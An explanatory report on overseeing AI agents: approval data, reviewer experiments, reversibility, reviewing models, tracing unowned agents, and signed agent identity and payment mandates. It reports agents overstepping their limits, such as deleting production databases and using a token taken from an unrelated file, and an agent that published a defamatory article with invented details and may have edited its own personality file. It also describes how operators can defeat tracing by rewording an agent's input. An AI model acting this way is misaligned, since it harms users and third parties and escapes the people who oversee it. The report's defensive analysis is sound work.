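Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on how people supervise agents in everyday use. Anthropic studied whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

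| Measure | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets every action through automatically | Claude Code | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions; over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | Claude Code | 5% for users with around 10 sessions; about 9% for experienced users |
| Length of the longest 0.1% of turns | Claude Code | From under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 |
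| Tool calls with some human involvement | Customers' agents | 73% overall; 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones |
| Tool calls that appear irreversible | Customers' agents | 0.8% |

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, much less than the longest ones. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude classified the customers' tool calls and Anthropic found that it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later, or whether some actions took place only in a test.

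Irreversible actions make up a small share of this sample, about 8,000 calls. It is hard to judge from a single call whether someone can undo it. The request that deleted PocketOS's database was permanent under Railway's rules on 24 April, but it would have been reversible for 48 hours under the rules Railway later adopted.

### Experiments on what reviewers notice

Usage data show when people step in, but not which mistakes they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied missed mistakes by giving 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that passed the available checks but had a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed.

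Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, while feeling highly confident, because they made only general checks, did not produce evidence that would have revealed the problem, or misread the evidence they had. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one described how this happens: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

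Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions in areas such as email, purchases and private data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second left the decisions to a model. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

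The rules gave the weakest protection, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. They then approved many of the actions they had wanted to be asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group.

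Those 148 were about 60% of the unwanted actions the group faced. Given the 20-point difference, people who had to approve every action still let through roughly four in ten. The simulation didn't involve real money or messages, which may have made participants less careful. But it lasted only 18 actions, far fewer than many real runs.

Fatigue alone is unlikely to explain these results, because the group with rules saw fewer prompts (an average of 10.9 instead of 18) but approved more of the unwanted actions. Many of those actions may have looked useful or harmless on their own. A permission prompt for sending an email does not show the user that nobody requested the email.

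*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, over longer periods, a guard that asks for approval more often can be less safe because the reviewer tires. In an invented example, an agent takes 200 actions, ten of them dangerous. One guard sends 20 actions for approval, including eight of the dangerous ones, and an alert reviewer stops seven. Another sends all 200, and the reviewer, who by the end is approving actions without checking them, stops only five. The best number of prompts depends on how quickly the reviewer tires and how well the guard picks out dangerous actions.

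The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts. This does not prove that reviewers have stopped reading, because a careful reviewer will also approve most requests if most are harmless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests better tests. An employer can check whether reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or plant known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses them can take a break or hand over to a colleague. This approach suits a company with a team of reviewers better than the office manager of a small architecture firm, who has no colleague to take over.

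### Lost oversight or a different kind of supervision

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they have less reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, monitor it live and review the results afterwards. A developer who confines an agent to a test database and reviews its changes before release loses little control by letting it run without approval prompts.

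But the interruption rate counts all interruptions, and only some correct a mistake. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% users wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more input. The figures are averages for users with similar experience, so they don't show whether the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt.

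To intervene when necessary, people also need a visible sign of trouble and enough time to react. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and looked like progress on a staging task. Dhanorkar found that developers often treat successful tests as a guarantee that code is correct, but the hidden defects that Dissanayake and colleagues used passed the available checks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) treats locating and defining an error as a separate task for people supervising agents that operate a computer, one they must complete before they can make a useful correction.

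Anthropic's interpretation is therefore convincing for work that people can test and undo, including much of programming, but less so for payments, messages to customers and live databases. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare results before release, and that the change may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

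Anthropic also concludes that policy should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since approval prompts slow its product down. Yan's results only partly support it. Requiring approval for every action blocked more overreach than the rules did, but it was far from reliable.

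### Approval only for irreversible actions

One alternative is to interrupt people only before actions they cannot undo. If Anthropic's average of 0.8% irreversible actions applied to a run of 250 tool calls, the user would see about two prompts instead of 250.

The software then has to recognise those two. Cursor promised guardrails against commands that could destroy production environments, according to documentation quoted by Crane, but the deletion still went through. Such protections can fail because they check only the text of a command, and the same command can be harmless in one folder and destructive in another. Zhong and colleagues identified this problem in 52 reports.

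The service that carries out an action is often in a better position to judge it. Railway's systems could have looked up which environment the volume belonged to and named it in a confirmation request. If the service asked for confirmation itself, this would also work for agents whose makers provide no confirmation prompts.

It is less certain that people would read rare prompts more carefully. In Yan's experiment, cutting the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 brought no improvement, but 11 is still far more than two. The prompts would probably have to state the consequence and whether the user had asked for it.

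### Making actions reversible

The evidence is strongest for reversibility, because it limited the damage in both incidents. Lemkin used Replit's rollback, and Railway restored PocketOS's data from a snapshot. Neither recovery required anyone to notice the mistake in time to stop it.

Zhong and colleagues built a system on this principle, called YoloFS, for files on a user's own computer. It keeps an agent's changes in a holding area until the user accepts them. It also records what each command changed, so the agent can notice unexpected effects and undo them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents corrected the damage themselves in eight. In the other three, the changes appeared to fit the goal, but the user could still reject them before they became final.

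On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but those using it needed fewer responses from the user. This is good evidence that safety doesn't always require more prompts. YoloFS would not have held back the PocketOS deletion, because that happened on Railway's servers. But it can prompt the user before an agent opens a sensitive file, which might have kept the agent from reading the token.

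A holding area also moves the human decision to the end of the task. The user still has to spot a harmful change among the useful ones, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often missed hidden defects.

Some actions are irreversible. A company cannot unsend an email to a customer, and although it can replace a leaked password, it cannot make the recipient forget the old one. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the harm was partly or wholly unrecoverable in the reports where they could determine the outcome.

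Recovery systems also have to cover the kind of deletion that occurs. A children's science education business later cited the PocketOS recovery when it asked Railway to restore data that someone had accidentally deleted from a database. The reply in the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called the two cases "very different scenarios". Railway's safeguards covered the loss of a whole volume, but in this case the volume still existed and only its contents were gone.

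Deletions can also be reversed only for a limited time. Railway allows 48 hours, and Replit gives customers on its Core plan seven days of history for production databases, according to its *Data recovery* page. Either limit would be enough for a company whose live service fails at once, but the architecture firm's bookkeeper discovered the cancelled subscription only in spring, too late for both. For tasks that people check once a year, someone other than the agent has to be told about a deletion while it can still be reversed.

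### A second model as reviewer

A company can also leave approvals to another model, which avoids the problem of human reviewers getting tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether the agent's action may go ahead. In Anthropic's example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code), and the agent found matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. The classifier would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex.

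In Yan's experiment, a reviewing model blocked 14.5 percentage points more overreach than the users' own rules (confidence interval 3.2 to 25.8). It blocked about six points less than people who were asked to approve each action, a difference that could be due to chance in a study of this size. A reviewing model is probably a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise approve everything automatically. Yan also cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the request was deliberately ambiguous.

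A reviewing model can also repeat the first model's mistake if it relies on the same information. At PocketOS, the conversation was about staging, and the request identified the volume only by a code. A reviewer without access to Railway's records could have accepted that the volume was a test copy. But it would still have had good reason to stop the deletion, because nobody had asked for it and the token came from a file unrelated to the task.

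## An agent with no known owner, and a method for tracing such agents

In February 2026 an agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh after he refused its code. Shambaugh did not know whose agent it was, whereas SaaStr and PocketOS knew that their own agents had deleted their data. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh stayed silent for six days and then came forward anonymously.

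### The attack on Shambaugh

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. On 10 February an agent using the name MJ Rathbun sent the project a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub, where the project is developed. According to Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, the agent had replaced one function in all 52 places where it occurred, and the first version failed the automatic tests almost immediately. Willison (2026) notes that the task was labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for work suited to newcomers.

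Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib had received a surge of poor submissions from coding agents, so it required a human to take part in any new code and show that they understood it. He closed the agent's request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words, which accused him of prejudice and insecurity and of trying to "protect his little fiefdom". The agent had searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material, and presented some invented details as fact. It later apologised, but left the article online and went on submitting code to other projects.

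Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that turns a language model into an agent on the user's own computer. The programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version in November 2025. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by Bau Lab at Northeastern University, describes these agents as persistent because each has its own files and memory and keeps running when nobody is talking to it. Users give instructions through messaging apps such as Signal or Telegram. OpenClaw has no language model of its own, so it usually sends requests to a hosted one such as Claude or GPT, though users can run an open model themselves.

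Nobody has to register to set up such an agent. Shambaugh concluded that no central company could shut these agents down and that finding the computer running one was impossible in practice. This is a fair description of OpenClaw, but GitHub hosted Rathbun's account and blog and could have suspended them. That would have stopped the agent on GitHub without revealing who ran it.

### What the operator said

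The operator's statement appeared on the agent's own blog. Feedbagel's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun* quotes its opening, including the line "I'm not going to tell you who I am." Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming the agent to prove it by posting a key on one of its accounts. Posting on the blog is similar proof, but it shows only that the writer controlled the account.

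Shambaugh summarises the operator's statement in a later post. The operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. These measures protected the operator but did not restrict what the agent could publish about other people.

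The operator supervised the agent mostly through messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication, and claimed to have responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to "act more professional". The operator did not explain in the statement why the agent kept running for six days after the article. The apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

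The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the text file in which OpenClaw users describe an agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, to champion free speech, and "Don't be an asshole." Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The file invited the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had been added or changed. The agent may therefore have written part of the personality that led to the attack.

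### How far the agent acted by itself

Not everyone accepted that an agent had done this alone. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* pointed out that the public evidence could not rule out a person posing as an agent. The incident title in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) describes the agent as having "allegedly" published the post.

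Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article with little involvement from its operator, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or produced it by hand with a chatbot.

Shambaugh's best evidence is the account's activity on GitHub. He found that it was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that the article appeared eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept that up. The agent's posts also differ in style from the operator's statement, which has spelling mistakes and a less uniform tone. But this evidence shows mainly that software was running and writing. The operator could have requested the article in one short message, and the activity on GitHub would look the same.

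The agent's own comments do little to identify its owner. In one, it wrote that its operator had given it guidance after the incident, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance.

Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario doesn't matter for the public, because harassment that is easy to carry out and hard to trace is a threat either way. It does matter for accountability, since ordering an attack is worse than failing to supervise an agent. But even by the operator's own account, the lack of supervision was deliberate.

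The missing evidence is the conversation between the operator and the agent. OpenClaw would have sent the operator's messages to whichever model was in use, so the companies hosting the models may have had copies. To find those copies, an investigator would have needed to know which company to ask and which account to look for.

### Connecting the conduct to the account

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for tracing agents with no known owner. The affected party can see what an agent did but not which vendor's model it used. The vendor can see the customer's account but not the agent's actions, so neither party can link the actions to the account on its own. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, the company had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor from the attack traffic.

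The method introduces a third party that can work with both:

1. The affected party reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The body puts a distinctive signal, which Chocron and colleagues call a canary, into something the agent will read. It notes when the agent reads it.
3. It sends the signal and a short time window to each participating vendor.
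4. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks those that match.
5. The vendor warns the operator, restricts the account or gives the result to the authorised body for an investigation.

Rathbun would have been easy to reach, because it regularly checked GitHub for mentions and answered comments. GitHub's abuse team could have replied to it with an invented reference code and asked vendors to search for that code in the minutes before the agent's next comment. Switching between vendors would not have protected the operator much, because only the vendor in use at that moment would have needed to find the code, although the abuse team would have had to ask all of them.

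An agent that chooses its own contacts is harder to reach, because the authorised body has to predict where the agent will go next and place the signal there. If the agent is working through a company's staff directory, for example, the next person on the list is a good guess. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the signal and the attempt fails, but no one is falsely accused.

### Signals in the wording and in the meaning

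A lexical signal is an exact string of characters, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. The vendor searches its logs for it. Any passage that is long enough and unique within the time window also works, so Shambaugh's comment closing the pull request might have been enough without a planted string.

However, the thread was public, so as the story spread, other people's AI assistants would have read the same page, and their sessions would contain the same words. Searching only the few minutes before the agent's reply would exclude most of these sessions, while a search of the following week would return many from people who were just curious about the story.

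Exact strings can also be lost unintentionally. An agent that makes phone calls may mishear a code, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before passing it to the model. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use semantic signals, which are properties of the content's meaning, style or structure, such as a caller's angry tone or a web page written like a charity's. A vendor can detect these with a classifier, a program trained to recognise them, even if the wording has changed.

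Many ordinary sessions also involve an angry caller, so one property is not enough to identify an agent. The authorised body starts with a list of *n* properties and secretly draws a random set *K* containing *k* of them. If *D* is the set of properties the classifier detects in a session, the session matches when

|*D* ∩ *K*| ≥ *m*.

A session matches if it contains at least *m* of the *k* secret properties. With *k* = 5 and *m* = 3, any three of the five are enough, but two are not, even if the session also contains ten other properties from the list.

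Searching for a combination of properties can produce fewer false matches than searching for one. As a hypothetical example, suppose each property appears in 10% of ordinary sessions, independently of the others. A search for one property would wrongly match 10% of those sessions, but a search for at least three out of five would match only about 0.9%. Real properties often occur together, so Chocron and colleagues measured the false matches instead of calculating them. Raising *m* reduces false matches but also makes the vendor miss more of the sessions it is looking for.

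### Results in three settings

Lexical signals worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to remove them. The search found every reference code inserted into a conversation and every code planted in the websites used for hacking exercises. The main difficulty was getting the code to the model. When a language model first extracted web page contents, it dropped some visible codes, although each of the eight shown in the results got through more than 60% of the time.

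Chocron and colleagues tested semantic signals in three settings:

- **Conversations:** a small language model generated 200,000 conversations on everyday topics, and the researchers added signals to the human side. The list had 30 properties.
- **Web pages:** the researchers added signals to pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages.
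- **Hacking exercises:** an agent tried to find hidden text on 15 deliberately vulnerable websites, some of which contained signals.

The table shows results with five secret properties. "Reworded" means that software rephrased the content without being given the list of possible properties, and "targeted" means that it was given the list but not told which five were in use.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Found after rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
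|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even a low false-match rate in the last column matters, because almost every session a vendor searches belongs to someone else. If 100,000 sessions were active in the window, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 1,500 wrong candidates, and 10.6% would produce 10,600. A stricter rule, which required a conversation to contain six of nine properties, reduced false matches to 0.20%, or about 200 in 100,000, but the search then found only 79.0% of marked conversations.

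Chocron and colleagues present the result as a ranked list for people to review, not as proof. A semantic match therefore justifies looking more closely at an account but not suspending it. An authorised body could narrow the list by repeating the procedure with a new secret set and keeping only the accounts that matched both times. This requires the agent to keep reading what the body sends, and it helps less if an innocent account that matched once is likely to match again.

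The detection rates may also be somewhat too high. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to find properties in. The figures for hacking exercises come from only 28 marked sessions, so each session changes the detection rate by 3.6 percentage points. The conversations were synthetic, and real people may write in more varied ways.

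The computation a search requires depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the whole log. In a test of lexical search on 2,000 to 13,000 documents, search time grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching the text as tokens, the form the model processes, took about half as long as searching character by character. These results make it plausible that even a large vendor could search a few minutes' traffic, although the test was much smaller. Semantic search requires more computation because the vendor has to run a classifier on every active session. Vendors already use similar classifiers to detect misuse, so they would not have to build the system from scratch.

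### The price of evasion

A malicious operator can use software to alter the agent's input before it reaches the vendor, which easily destroys a reference code. Chocron and colleagues argue that semantic signals are harder to remove because the agent depends on the information that carries them. A scam agent, for example, becomes less effective if the operator removes signs that its victim is frightened or suspicious.

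The experiments partly support this argument. In conversations with nine signals, targeted rewriting removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers and roughly doubled the length of the messages. In one set of hacking exercises, targeted rewriting reduced the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. At the strict settings tested, an operator who discarded every session that might contain a match would also lose much ordinary material, from 43% of hacking sessions to 84% of conversations.

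But these losses in usefulness were measured in different settings from those in the table. In the hacking exercises with five signals, the agent succeeded slightly more often with targeted rewriting (25%) than without it (21%), probably by chance because there were so few sessions. The experiments therefore do not establish how much usefulness an operator would have to give up to reduce detection as much as the table shows.

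The result for conversations is the most worrying, because scams and harassment happen there. With five signals, targeted rewriting reduced detection from 96.4% to 19.2%. Using nine signals and a threshold of four raised detection after rewriting to 47%. The method would then be useful against an operator who runs hundreds of scam conversations, since the authorised body could try again when the operator contacts another victim, but it is much less reliable when there is only one chance.

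### Agents and records the search cannot reach

The method does not work for an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computers, because no vendor has a log. It can trace an agent that uses an open model if the operator rents the model from a hosting company. Chocron and colleagues argue that even malicious operators often use hosted models because they are convenient and more capable. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets.

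Agents may not keep relying on commercial models. A contributor to the discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents that could copy themselves to other machines, expects early versions to call leading commercial models and later ones to run their own as open models improve. If vendors traced agents routinely, operators with something to hide would have another reason to stop using the vendors' models. The method would then catch mainly careless operators. It would still be worthwhile, because careless operators can do real harm and the inexpensive lexical signals work best against them.

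The vendor must also still have the relevant log. It keeps no searchable logs for customers with zero data retention, and it may delete other logs before an affected party notices the harm.

A match may also lead to another company first. PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so Anthropic might have found Cursor's account in its records instead of PocketOS's. Cursor would then have had to search its own records for the customer. If a customer has registered with false details, investigators would need payment records or other evidence to identify them.

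The method depends on vendors agreeing to search. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor is honest and carries out authorised requests faithfully. An operator could choose a vendor that refuses, or one in a country where the authorised body has no influence. The proposal also creates work and legal risk for vendors, while most of the benefit goes to people who are not their customers.

### Redress and anonymity

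Communities differ in how much they can do about a stranger's agent. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* suggests that actuaries would probably identify and discipline anyone whose agent took their professional exams. Matplotlib's maintainers accept code from strangers and can do little about an agent's submission except reject it. Shambaugh therefore called for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and making operators liable, and for platforms to be required to enforce those rules.

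Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that investigators can already trace individual agents through platform records, payments and court orders. But each case requires separate work by several organisations, which will not be practical if incidents become common. The main advantage of their method is speed. A vendor that found Rathbun's account could have told the operator about the article within hours, or paused the agent while someone looked into it.

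Neither step requires the victim to learn the operator's name, which matters because public exposure can lead to punishment out of proportion to the harm. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one commenter condemned the operator for avoiding responsibility, while another, who had seen internet mobs in action, sympathised with the wish to stay anonymous. In another thread, a commenter mentioned an amateur investigation that might already have identified the operator. Shambaugh had also found clues but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

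The same method could expose people who have harmed nobody, because it finds the account whose assistant read a signal, and reading one is not misconduct. A government could place a signal on a banned news site and ask which accounts had opened the page with an AI assistant. An employer could do the same to find an anonymous critic who uses an agent to read messages and publish replies. A shop that objects to shopping agents, as Amazon does, could describe ordinary purchases as abuse and ask whose agents made them.

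Chocron and colleagues propose safeguards against this. Vendors would accept requests only from authorised bodies with a legitimate reason, and would limit the number of requests and keep a record of them. The vendor would run the search itself, so the requesting body would not see unrelated conversations. Someone would review the result before the vendor acted on it. Ordinary operators would not have to register or identify their agents in advance, which makes the method less intrusive than a general identity requirement.

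Even so, the vendor has to search the sessions of many people who are not under suspicion. Chocron and colleagues also want requests kept secret from the operator, which makes sense while an agent is still active. But if the secrecy never ended, a person the vendor had wrongly identified might have no chance to object. Telling the operator once the investigation is over would make abuse easier to challenge and have little downside.

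The hardest decision is who may request a search. Chocron and colleagues name law-enforcement agencies, platform abuse teams and infrastructure providers as possible authorised bodies. These bodies have different interests, and a platform may be both the victim of an agent and a competitor of the company that makes it. A sensible rule would require independent approval, for example by a court, and more evidence before a vendor disclosed a customer's name than before it sent that customer a warning. In his first post, Shambaugh asked anyone who might be running the agent to check what it had been doing. A vendor could have passed that message to the operator without telling Shambaugh the operator's name.

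## Signed proof of who an agent is and what it may buy

If an agent's requests identified the service behind it, people would rarely need to trace it through vendors' logs. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, would let a service prove to websites with a digital signature that a request came from its agent. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses signatures to show what a shopper has allowed an agent to buy.

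### Why names and network addresses are not enough

A website cannot rely on the user-agent string to identify an agent, because a program can send another program's name, as Amazon said Comet did. A program may do this for an innocent reason. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, may have to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly, even if its maker wants websites to recognise it.

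Network addresses are harder to fake but can identify the wrong company, because an agent service that rents computers from a cloud provider uses the provider's addresses. The service could buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may have a bad reputation from a previous owner. It could instead use passwords, but it would have to arrange one with each website separately.

A digital signature needs no shared secret. The service creates two linked keys, keeps the private one and publishes the other. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. The public key cannot produce new signatures, and if someone changes the signed part of the message, the check fails.

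### One signed request

Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. In September 2026 their proposal became a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, so details may still change. Suppose the architecture firm's agent runs in the cloud of an agent service and opens the bookkeeping seller's billing page:

1. The service has already published its public key in a directory, a small file at a reserved location on its own web domain.
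2. The service's software signs the request. The signature covers at least the seller's domain name and the address of the directory, along with an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra lines, which contain the signature, a description of what it covers and the directory's address.
4. The seller's server fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, finds the right key and keeps a copy for later requests.
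5. The server checks the signature. If it is valid, the server can log the directory's address as the sender's identity and apply the seller's own rules, which may be to show the page, slow the agent down or turn it away.

The seller needs no earlier contact with the service. If the service changes its keys, the seller will still recognise it, because the directory's address stays the same.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that directory signed the request. Unless the key has leaked or someone has reused an old signature, the signature identifies the service that sent the request. With the cancelled bookkeeping program, the seller's log would have shown the agent service beside the manager's account, and nobody would have assumed the manager had clicked.

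The signature does not show who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Meunier and Major deliberately left user identity and delegation out of the proposal. Even with the signature, the seller would not have known that the manager wanted to cancel only unused subscriptions.

The signature may also cover only the seller's domain name, in which case anyone who obtains it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The signature in the draft's example lasts about three hours, and Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24. An attacker could make a request look as if it came from the agent service, but would still need the manager's login to cancel anything.

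A service can prevent much of this by also signing the page address and the type of request. To protect the contents of a submitted form, it has to add a hash of them. The draft does not require the hash because most automated requests only fetch pages, but a dispute over a cancellation depends on what the form contained. A service that wants its signatures to count as evidence should therefore include the hash.

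Stolen keys are another weakness. The service can remove a stolen key from its directory, but websites that have stored a copy will accept the key until they refresh their copy. The draft's sample directory allows them to wait a day before refreshing.

Web Bot Auth suits cloud agents better than browsers such as Comet, which run on the customer's computer. If the vendor installed the same private key on every customer's computer, someone would soon extract it. The vendor could instead sign each request on its own servers. It could also give each device its own key, but websites could then use the keys to recognise individual customers.

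### Adding the user and the permission

Before the draft, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Chan, Kolt and colleagues, had proposed a more informative identifier. Each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have its own ID, much as an aircraft has its own registration as well as a model name. The ID would link to information such as safety certifications or whom to contact about a malfunction. With Web Bot Auth alone, the bookkeeping seller could complain to the agent service, but the service would have to work out which of its many runs had cancelled the subscription, whereas an instance ID would identify the run.

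Even an instance ID does not show what the user has permitted. South, Marro and colleagues addressed this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind "sign in with" buttons. Their design uses three tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links them and sets out what the agent may do. A seller could then let an agent read invoices but not make cancellations.

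They also propose translating permissions from plain language into rules that software can enforce. For the architecture firm, this translation would be the difficult step. If the software turned "unused" into "no sign-in for 90 days", the manager's delegation would validly authorise the wrong cancellation. The manager could at least read the rule before approving it, which they couldn't do when the agent decided what "unused" meant during the run.

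### NIST's work on agent identity

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, is still at an early stage in its work on agent standards. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Earlier that month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues published a draft concept paper for a possible project, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on how organisations use agents, which standards they apply, and how to identify, authorise and audit agents. It also asked about non-repudiation, meaning evidence that stops someone from credibly denying an action later.

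The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session listed for 10 November, described the next step as a planned project to demonstrate how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents. NIST has also started a series of posts on the subject, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, covers design principles. This work is preparation for practical guidance, and NIST has not yet finished a standard that a shop could use to decide which agents to admit.

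PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that intelligence official Doug Cossa said the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents.

### Following one purchase through AP2

AP2 covers a narrower kind of permission than South and colleagues' design. It is based on mandates, signed digital documents that record what a user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, because a language model can make mistakes or follow injected instructions. Ordinary program code must therefore do all the checks, and the trusted surface, the screen where the user approves a mandate, may not rely on a language model.

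If the user is present, they approve the finished basket. If they want the agent to buy something later, they sign "open" mandates that set limits, and the agent adds "closed" mandates for a particular basket. In an invented example, a shopper asks an agent to buy a replacement filter for a water jug once one costs less than $40. The agent finds two filters, A and B, and wrongly concludes that both fit, when only A does.

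The agent drafts two mandates that limit what it may buy. The open checkout mandate covers one filter, either A or B, from either of two shops, and the open payment mandate covers up to $40 from a particular card. The trusted surface displays both, and the shopper approves them with a fingerprint. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so a program that copies them cannot use them without the agent's private key.

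Three days later, one of the shops offers B for $32. The agent puts it in a basket, and the shop signs a record of the item and the price.

To pay, the agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of the shop's signed record, which ties them to this basket. It sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds the shopper's card details. The provider checks the limits and issues a payment token for this purchase. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks that B is on the list. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to the basket and takes the money.

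The shop signs a receipt for the order, and the processor signs one for the payment. Each receipt contains a hash of the mandate it was issued for, so an investigator can later check that the documents belong together.

Every check succeeds, and the filter does not fit.

| Question in the dispute | What the signed documents establish |
|---|---|
| Did someone change the item or price after the shop signed the basket? | No, because the hash and the shop's signature still match. |
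| Did the agent stay within its limits? | Yes. B was on the list, the shop was allowed and $32 is less than $40. |
| Did the shopper approve filter B? | Yes, as one of two options, provided the shopper's own key signed the mandate. |
| Did the shopper know that B might not fit? | Unsettled. The mandates list products and do not mention the jug. |
| Why did the agent choose B? | Unsettled. Its search and reasoning are not part of the mandates. |
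| Who has to bear the loss? | Unsettled. This depends on the shop's return policy, the payment network's rules and the law. |

The result would be different if the agent had bought filter C, which also cost $32 but was not on the list. The shop should have refused the order, and comparing the mandate with the basket would show that it had not. In its guide to disputes, an earlier version of AP2 distinguished these two kinds of mistake but left each payment network to set its own liability rules. Whether an agent's purchase binds the user is a separate legal question.

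If the mandates had limited only the shop and the price, C would have been within the limits too. Detailed limits therefore settle more disputes, but they require the shopper to do more of the work they wanted to delegate. Some wishes are hard to turn into limits, as in the earlier version's example of someone who wants two concert tickets for up to $1,000, as close to the main stage as possible. If three kinds of seat might qualify, the seller can bring the user back to choose between them. This is a sensible safeguard, but a shop has little reason to use it often if it loses sales when buyers don't return.

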